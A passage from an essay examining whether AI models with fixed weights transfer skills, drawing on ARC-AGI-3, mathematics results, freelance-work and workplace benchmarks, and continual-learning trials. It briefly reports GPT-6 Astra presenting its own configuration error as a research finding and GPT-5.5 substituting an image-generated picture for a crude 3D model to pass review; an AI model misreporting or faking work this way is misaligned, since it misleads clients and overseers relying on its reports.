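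If the Foundation is right about the practice, the coverage claim is true of these two tests, and $c$, the share of familiar problems in the earlier formula, was higher than their designers intended. Some transfer must still have taken place, because the private rules were new, but transfer between puzzles of one format is too narrow to show how a model will cope in a new job.

### Games without instructions

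ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and contain no information about the particular game.

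A player might press a key and see a small square move, find that it stops at a dark line, and discover after some wandering that touching another shape opens a gap in the line. Later levels combine the rules learned so far. The examples in the older puzzles contained everything the solver needed, but here the player has to get the information by acting and also work out the goal.

The designers also tried to make dense practice less useful. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private, and the private ones deliberately use rules that overlap little with the public ones. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each need a 1,000-line program would be too similar if a single 1,000-line program could solve both. The designers also excluded letters, numbers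 and cultural symbols, and avoided resemblances to existing video games.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. As with the grids, "humans solve 100%" means that some testers solved each game, not that the average tester solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

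The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median successful human finished a level in $h$ actions and the model needed $a$, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count. Later levels carry more weight, and in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total. The Foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions.

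At release, the best model scored 0.50%. If each of the 55 semi-private games has five levels, a model would get roughly this score by finishing only the first level of four games at human speed. The 0.50% figure comes from the April revision of the Foundation's paper. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for the same model, when the scoring still used the second-best human out of ten as its standard.

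### From under 1% to nearly 100%

They did not fail for long. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores below 0.5%, and Backlist reproduces an announcement by ARC Prize that Claude Opus 4.8 had set a record with 1.5%. The scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for OpenAI's next flagship. These are the official scores, with a minimal harness that is the same for every company:

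| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the features OpenAI built for managing long sessions, and Astra scored 99.9%. At the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

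Astra was one of several exceptions. In ARC Prize's list of results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100.00%. Scores this high probably come from harnesses like the Provider Adapter, so they don't continue the series in the table above.

In these games, Astra needed less experience than people did to learn something new, which bears directly on Sutskever's statement that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Astra had trained on vastly more text than any person reads, and Chollet's formula would count the relevant part of that text against it, though people also bring prior knowledge to a video game. The comparison also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost about \$18,800 for the 55 games, or roughly \$340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$13 for each game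 they attempted.

### What the two harnesses reveal about memory

The same weights produced both the 62.7% and the 99.9%. That fact is more useful than the argument that the difference started about which figure is the real one.

OpenAI had investigated in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its models reason privately before each move. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and having the model summarise the session when it grew too long, which is called compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

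OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings, and it reported the result on the easier, public games. The Decoder's headline comparison with Opus 5 is therefore not like for like, since ARC Prize's official scores never use the public set. But ARC Prize's own test of Astra found a similar effect on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
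| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It did better there when it could reason more before each move, apart from the odd result with no reasoning. In the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference, because Astra could remember what it had worked out and didn't need to reason as much about each move. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

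TNW's article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, printed between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Some people quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute the higher score to optimised software around the model. The objection would be strong if the software contained hints about the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet excludes harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet his criteria, and allowing them is reasonable because a person learning a new job can normally remember what they have just done.

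In the Foundation's early trials, a hand-built harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The Foundation concludes that strategies built for known games don't carry over to unknown ones. But the game with the high score isn't among the three that the Foundation says the builders had worked on, so the harness may have transferred to one new game but not to the other. In either case, the model could read the screen and choose sensible moves in March, when its official score was close to zero.

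### Learning during the session or practice before it

For the fixed-weights claim, ARC-AGI-3 is the most damaging result so far. Astra had not seen the private games, nobody told it the rules, and its weights did not change while it played. It still learned the rules and used them efficiently. The comparison of harnesses makes this more convincing. If Astra had arrived knowing how to play, losing its memory between moves would have mattered less. (It would still have mattered somewhat, because even an expert has to keep track of a plan.)

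The Standard harness also provides some evidence on whether notes can substitute for changes to a model's weights. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. For example, the note "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. Other notes list the screen position of each control or the steps of an unfinished plan. Astra scored 62.7% with only notes like these to rely on. The critics' argument that a model won't understand its own notes therefore doesn't hold for rules of this depth, though it may hold for deeper ones. People usually learn an ARC-AGI-3 game in under ten minutes, whereas a student needs months to learn linear algebra.

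When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would go, and checked those predictions against what happened. These programs resemble the Python generators that the strongest models wrote for Brainfuck. The human testers had no such tools, so this run can't be compared with theirs.

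The rival explanation is that developers trained their models for the games, as they may have done for the grids. Three of the games have been public since July 2025 and the full public set since March 2026, so developers had months to generate similar ones. The Foundation calls training on such games overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect a company's training data. In its analysis of Astra, the Foundation doesn't accuse OpenAI of this and describes the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

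The results of smaller models give this explanation some support:

| Model, October–November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves four-fifths of the harder grid puzzles but scores only 2.55% in the games. If its grid score reflected a general ability to work out unknown rules, we would expect it to do better in the games. The coverage and transfer claims predict this pattern, but the low score may have more mundane causes. The games require exploration and memory over long sessions, their scoring heavily penalizes slowness, and Sol's results show how much the wrong harness can lower a score.

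Even if developers did practise on look-alikes, the result would mean something different from what it meant for the grids. Practice on thousands of generated games can teach a model how to explore, which hypotheses to try first and when to give one up, but not the rules of a new game. This is meta-learning, which needs no change of weights for a new case that resembles the practised ones, as in the coin example. So the coverage claim could be true of ARC-AGI-3 while the fixed-weights claim is false. We still wouldn't know how far Astra's skill extends beyond turn-based games with hidden rules.

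OpenAI offers some evidence from video games. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and players had presumably written a lot about the original. OpenAI also says that Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, which is more than twenty years old and has many guides.

ARC Prize could inexpensively help to separate these explanations by running the models of March 2026, which finished training before the full test came out, on the private games with retained reasoning and compaction. If Opus 4.6 then scored 30% or 40%, much of its original failure would have come from the harness, and the transfer claim would lose its best recent example. If it still scored about 1%, something in later training would explain the higher scores of newer models. A new test in an unannounced format would be better, provided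 the Foundation used a fair harness from the first day. ARC Prize is considering what the next version of its test should measure.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and they lack the "complexity and open-endedness of the real world". They also don't test whether learning lasts from one session to the next, as it does for Patel's video editors.

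### Mathematics without an answer key

Open problems in research mathematics are a different kind of test, because nobody knows the solution or even whether there is one. By contrast, a game designer knows how each game works, and some member of the public has already won it.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath includes both problems with known answers and unsolved problems. Its hardest ordinary tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers their authors know. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on it. On a separate set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, Astra solved 2, or 3%, within a fixed budget.

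The fall from 98% to 3% doesn't prove that the model can only do what others have done, because the unsolved problems are much harder as well as newer. Mathematicians had already tried them and failed, and most professionals would probably solve none of the 68 on a comparable budget. The two successes are more informative than the 66 failures, since the training text contained no solutions for the model to remember.

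OpenAI has made larger claims, including that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of loops uses every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the edges of the six faces form six loops, and each edge belongs to exactly two faces. The difficulty is in proving this for every such network.

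In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the one behind its claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians can't quickly read 722 papers, so for now the ones with Lean proofs deserve much more confidence than the rest. Readers also can't infer much about the success rate from the number of successes unless OpenAI discloses how many problems the model attempted.

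In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The conjecture, made in 1859, concerns the zeros of a certain function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers occur. According to Mowshowitz, the Lean proof was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. He is a commentator reporting other people's work, and a result this important needs confirmation from number theorists. Lean can verify that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption.

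If the report holds up, the length of the original proof matters for the dispute about fixed weights, because no model could have kept 17.4 million lines in a context of a million tokens. The system that produced them must have stored proved results outside the model and built on them later. Such a library partly answers the critics' argument about long chains of discoveries, because a model can use a stored theorem without going through its proof again. Few other subjects have a comparable library. Mowshowitz's brief notice leaves unclear how much Alpöge contributed and whether Anthropic trained the model further during the work.

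### What counts as a new idea

In November 2025 a critic could still claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea, though the claim was already becoming hard to defend. The ARC Prize Foundation, which rarely praises language models, cites an example that the physicist Steve Hsu published late that year, in which an automated system built on a reasoning model found a new result in quantum physics. A year later, the claim is false if "idea" means a correct result that nobody had before. Even without the announcements that still await checking, the solutions to two Erdős problems and the results that come with Lean proofs contradict it.

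"Idea" can also mean a new concept. Cayley's theory of matrices gave other mathematicians a concept that they used for purposes he had not considered. A proof can settle a famous question without introducing a new concept, by combining known techniques in an untried order or by working through more cases than a person would have the patience to check. This difference is much like OMEGA's distinction between new strategies and new combinations.

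Expert reactions do not yet settle which kind of idea the new proofs contain. Mowshowitz quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summing up his thoughts on the recent results with one expletive repeated four times. Aaronson is astonished at what the systems proved, but his reaction does not show whether the proofs introduce concepts that others will want to use. To find out, people have to read the proofs. At a thousand lines a day, one person would need about 48 years to read the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis and about 11 weeks to read the shortened one, so shortening the proof makes the question answerable. Even then, mathematicians usually recognise an important concept by its later uses, which take time to appear.

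In its April paper, the Foundation argued that a reasoning model can automate a field if its training covers enough of the relevant knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. It added that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach, and it contrasted models with people, whose reasoning, it said, is not limited by their knowledge of the field. That contrast is overdrawn, because people also need years of study before they can prove theorems about prime numbers. But the two conditions fit the successes in mathematics well, since the published literature is enormous and Lean can check an attempted proof without a human reader.

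The new proofs therefore refute the narrowest version of the coverage claim, that models only repeat answers they have seen. They don't refute a broader version, because mathematics is among the subjects developers have trained models on most heavily. The proofs are also evidence that training on problems with known solutions transfers to unsolved ones, which is considerably more transfer than many critics expected in 2025. But they are poor evidence of transfer to work that no program can grade, such as Patel's elections and court cases.

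## How deployed systems perform in real work

Most employers can't check work automatically, as Lean checks proofs, so they look at a report or a drawing and decide whether they can use it. Proponents of the argument say that models are much less useful by this standard than their test scores suggest. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models do very well on hard tests while their economic impact "seems to be dramatically behind". Models have since improved a great deal at some kinds of paid work, and the remaining gap has several possible causes besides poor transfer.

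### Freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on jobs that human freelancers had already completed. It includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost \$200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained reviewers compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated only if the reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

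At launch, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or six. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, the best model passed 41.3%, or about 99, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report.

| Date | Best agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
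| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The next-best models in November, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only about half as much as Fable 5.2.

Some of the rise came from a better set-up. At launch, an agent could spend \$30 on a project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and \$50, or \$150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. Running the 2025 models in the new set-up would show how much of the improvement came from the set-up rather than the weights.

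The all-or-nothing grading also exaggerates changes in ability. Suppose each project has ten requirements, the model meets each one independently with probability $q$, and the client rejects the project if any requirement is missed. The pass rate is then $q^{10}$. A $q$ of 69% gives the launch score of 2.5%. Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%, would have a $q$ of 84%, and Fable 5.2 would have a $q$ of 92%. Real projects aren't this uniform, but the example shows how a model can meet most requirements and still fail nearly every project. A test that grades requirements separately would give a much higher score than one that grades whole projects, even if the model's skills transferred perfectly.

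The index excludes work that needs direct contact with a client, so missed office conversations don't explain the agents' failures. But it doesn't show that people transfer skills better than models do, because it compares the agents' work on each project with that of a specialist in the field. Few people could produce all of an acceptable animation, a building plan and a cleaned-up vocal track. Even a second specialist with the same brief wouldn't always match the first.

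The failures at launch were often basic. Scale AI classed 45.6% of failed projects as poor in quality, 35.7% as incomplete, and 17.6% as having technical faults such as empty or corrupt files (a project could have several faults). A corrupt file suggests a problem with the tools more than an inability to design a house. But agents also changed a house's design from one view to the next, which is harder to attribute to the tools. According to Welingelichte Kringen, projects with many files that must be consistent with each other remain among the hardest, while agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval.

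Even a score of 100% would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar tests and found that the tasks were relatively self-contained and well defined, meaning someone had already decided what needed doing and written it down.

### Work that nobody can grade automatically

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a person. Hong and colleagues still count every task as failed, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a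 later round, none of the newer models met the standard for an employee either.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low but would probably check before reporting a finding. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a graphic it was asked to design in Epoch's style, even though it had many examples to follow.

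Judgment was also the problem in two trials of machine-learning research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. The agents could not have remembered the answers because the work was unpublished, so the engineering is evidence of some transfer. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, though, and researchers judging work on their own question may have a particular answer in mind. It would help to know how often they would reject a capable doctoral student's work on the same question.

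Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2, which shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because it likewise found that agents were too optimistic about their own freelance work.

These observations fit the transfer claim reasonably well. In most RL, a program judges the answers, so a model gets little practice at judging them itself, and practice on gradable tasks may not teach it to. Sutskever suggests another cause. He recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and who remained articulate and seemed fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may serve people as a value function, a running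 estimate of how well things are going. If models have a poor value function, they could know how to do every part of a job and still fail to notice that it was going wrong. The critic's success suggests that some of the ability to notice problems is already in the weights, since a separate agent can find faults that the first one missed.

Developers can't easily fix the problem by using another model as the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models, then tested it on two newer ones.

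| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model and used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture. An AI judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to catch this, and operating such programs is among the things models do worst. Reinforcement learning with this judge would reward the fake picture. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is still useful for comparing them, but training models on freelance design at large scale without human graders would be risky.

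### What programmers get done

Programming should be the models' strongest area, since developers train them heavily on it and software can check much of their work. Mowshowitz cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate refers to an internal model that Anthropic had not released and that its engineers are unusually well placed to use.

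Across the wider industry, much of the extra activity doesn't reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. It is tempting to conclude that most of the additional code was bad. But suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that planning, review and testing take the rest. If programmers then write 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, the time per release falls to

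$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Slow review and planning could therefore produce the whole difference even if the code were perfect. The figures say little about transfer unless someone also measures how much of the code reviewers reject.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that avoided some of this difficulty by timing individual tasks. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, although afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

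Either missing context or poor transfer could explain the slowdown. These developers knew things about large, old projects that had never been written down, so no model could have had that information, and they had to read and correct the model's output. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time with the model.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. In *We Are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no change. METR did not trust these estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks on which they most wanted its help. That probably biased the results against AI. The first trial's finding of a 19% slowdown is a sound measurement of early 2025, but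 it is a poor guide to how developers perform with AI in late 2026.

### Time horizons and reliability

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has the model attempt them and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% horizon, $h$, is the human time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. For a task that takes people time $t$, the curve has the form

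$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^k$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can work for five hours, since it may finish such a task in minutes. It also doesn't mean that someone can rely on it for five-hour tasks, since it fails half of them.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a $k$ of about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplied the odds of success by only 1.5. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That extrapolation goes too far to be trusted, but it shows why an employer who needs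 a result to be right nearly every time may find little use for a model with a long 50% horizon.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of analyst questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, this would imply 91% accuracy on a single attempt. More likely, the model answers some questions correctly nearly every time and is unreliable on others.

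In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". When a model solves most of the longest tasks available, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% either depends on a handful of results or is longer than any task tested.

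The measure also depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This seems to hold in software, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person had needed. Models could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A long horizon in software therefore doesn't predict success at other work of the same length. The coverage claim would explain this well, since developers have given models far more practice at coding than at transcribing music. But models may also perceive sound and movement less well than text.

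### Using a computer like a person

Having models operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard is a useful test of Patel's argument about rehearsal. The results are easy to check, but models improved at this more slowly than at coding. Patel attributes the difference partly to how hard it is for models to practise on identical copies of real websites.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* also mentions two obstacles that are more mundane. Pre-training data contains far less good material combining images with text than good text alone, and video fills a model's context much faster than text does. Either could slow progress even if developers had perfect copies of every website.

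Recent scores suggest that the delay is ending. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75. These scores aren't directly comparable with the ones Amodei quoted to Patel, which came from the original OSWorld.

A system with such a score would be more useful if the score counted finished tasks rather than completed steps. Suppose a model has to book ten trips, each with ten steps, and it misses the payment step every time. It has completed 90% of the steps and booked no trips. If 72.6% is the share of tasks Astra finishes, a user can hand over most errands and check the results. If the score gives partial credit, as Epoch's 65% does, the share of finished tasks could be far lower.

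The improvement fits both Patel's account and Amodei's. Patel expected rapid progress once models could build faithful copies of websites to practise on, but better general ability, as in Amodei's account, would also help. The two accounts differ about programs that nobody has copied. If the improvement comes mostly from practice on copies, a model should be good with common email and office software and much worse with a specialist program of similar difficulty. Agents' trouble with 3D design files is some evidence for this, but designing in three dimensions is also harder than sending an email.

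### Large jobs that were new to the agents

Some agents have completed large jobs that no one had done before. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The finished translation could not have been in their training data, and the job was far larger than a typical test problem. But the agents had close guidance, because the old code specified what every part should do, and after a change they could run Bun's existing tests to see which parts still behaved wrongly. The port is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can complete a long job when feedback is fast and exact. It is weaker evidence that such a model can handle unfamiliar work, since training had already covered Zig, Rust and translation between languages.

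Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped its engineers with "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Anthropic sells these models and selected these successes, and it doesn't report how many attempts failed.

Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a smaller job that seems to have been less familiar. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model studied the keyboard's two control apps to learn how its lights and knob worked, then wrote six games that ran on the first try. Like the agents that learned Brainfuck with an interpreter, it got the information it lacked from its surroundings.

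He also told it to launch a business that would earn \$20,000 in a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. That is a lot of competent work on an open-ended request. It is still unknown whether anybody will pay for the newsletter, and Patel says results like that arrive only once and months later.

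### Telling the explanations apart

A failed job can look the same whether the model lacked a skill, a password or a decent program to work in. The explanations do predict different results if someone changes one condition at a time:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing context | The agent does much better once it has the notes and past examples that a good employee would know |
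| Poor tools | The same weights do much better in another harness |
| Slow review | Clients accept most of the work as it stands, but it waits a long time for their decision |
| Tests that omit part of the job | Work fails on qualities the test never measured, even in familiar kinds of task |
| Poor transfer | With context, tools and standards equal, the agent does much worse on kinds of task it hasn't practised, and people show a smaller drop |

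Each existing study covers part of this. Missing context can't be the only cause of failure, because the freelance projects came with complete briefs and Epoch's graphic task came with many examples. The results with the critic and the larger budgets show that tools and procedure matter. Slow review probably explains some of the missing software releases. Epoch's chart failed because it was cluttered, which a program checking the numbers would not have detected.

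None of the studies made the comparison in the table's last row. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) came closest to observing how ability spreads. It uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks drawn from a US government list of job tasks. If models improved only where developers had trained them, their abilities should rise sharply in a few narrow groups of tasks and stay flat elsewhere. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of this and describe progress as broad and continuous, which counts against the narrowest version of the coverage claim. But developers were also widening the training during those years, and the study included only tasks that a language model could do in text, so the study can't show whether models got better at transfer or were trained on a broader range of tasks.

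A developer could use its own records to make the missing comparison between work a model has practised and work it hasn't. It would pair jobs of a kind its RL environments covered with jobs of a kind they didn't, matching each pair on how long professionals take, how good the tools are and how complete the brief is. Professionals from neighbouring fields would do the same pairs, for example an interior designer who also attempts a stage set. The designer will probably do worse on the stage set too, so the model's drop would have to be clearly larger than hers to support the claim that models transfer skills less well than people. Unless developers disclose what their environments contain, outsiders can approximate this comparison only by guessing which jobs a model has practised.

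## Trials of learning after deployment

If released models fail on unfamiliar problems because their weights are fixed, models that keep learning after release should fail less often. Researchers have tested this with systems that keep earlier work in the context, write notes, search old notes, change their weights for a single problem, or change them permanently.

A trial of learning after deployment has to compare the system with a copy that starts afresh each time, because a strong model can score well without learning anything. To support the claim that fixed weights are a limitation, the trial also has to show that updating the weights achieves something that putting the same experience in the context would not. The result is stronger evidence if the system improves at a new kind of task. A model that plays fifty rounds of a game and then does better on new maps of that game has learned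 during use, but the developer could have trained it on the game before release.

### Context and written notes

The simplest way for a released model to learn is to keep its earlier work in its context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps on six series of related problems, each with a hidden pattern. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods, but the instructions don't mention this. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries for the first question and 3 for the tenth, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

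Each system goes through the series once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every problem. Its gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $r$ is the average reward. A system that averages 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, when the maximum is 1, has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, as it stood in late November 2026, gives slightly different figures from the paper:

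| Model | What it keeps | Gain (paper) | Gain (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A notepad that it rewrites | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Searchable memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | A notepad that it rewrites | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | A growing "playbook" (ACE) | 8.6% | 7.7% |

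Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepads and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4, searchable memories did as well as the full history in the paper and slightly better in November. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history. The evidence is stronger that all systems learned something with fixed weights and that none got much beyond a quarter of the possible improvement. The maximum reward is a theoretical ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the rest a person would achieve. Snorkel AI is still developing human baselines for some of the tasks.

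Some failures resemble the story of the two bugs. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a model that forecast furniture sales and learned that its forecast was too high. It lowered the forecast, learned that the new one was too low, and returned to the first instead of trying a number in between. In a medical task, a model with a notepad dismissed relevant definitions as belonging to a different study. The information was available in both cases, so these were failures to use experience rather than to store it.

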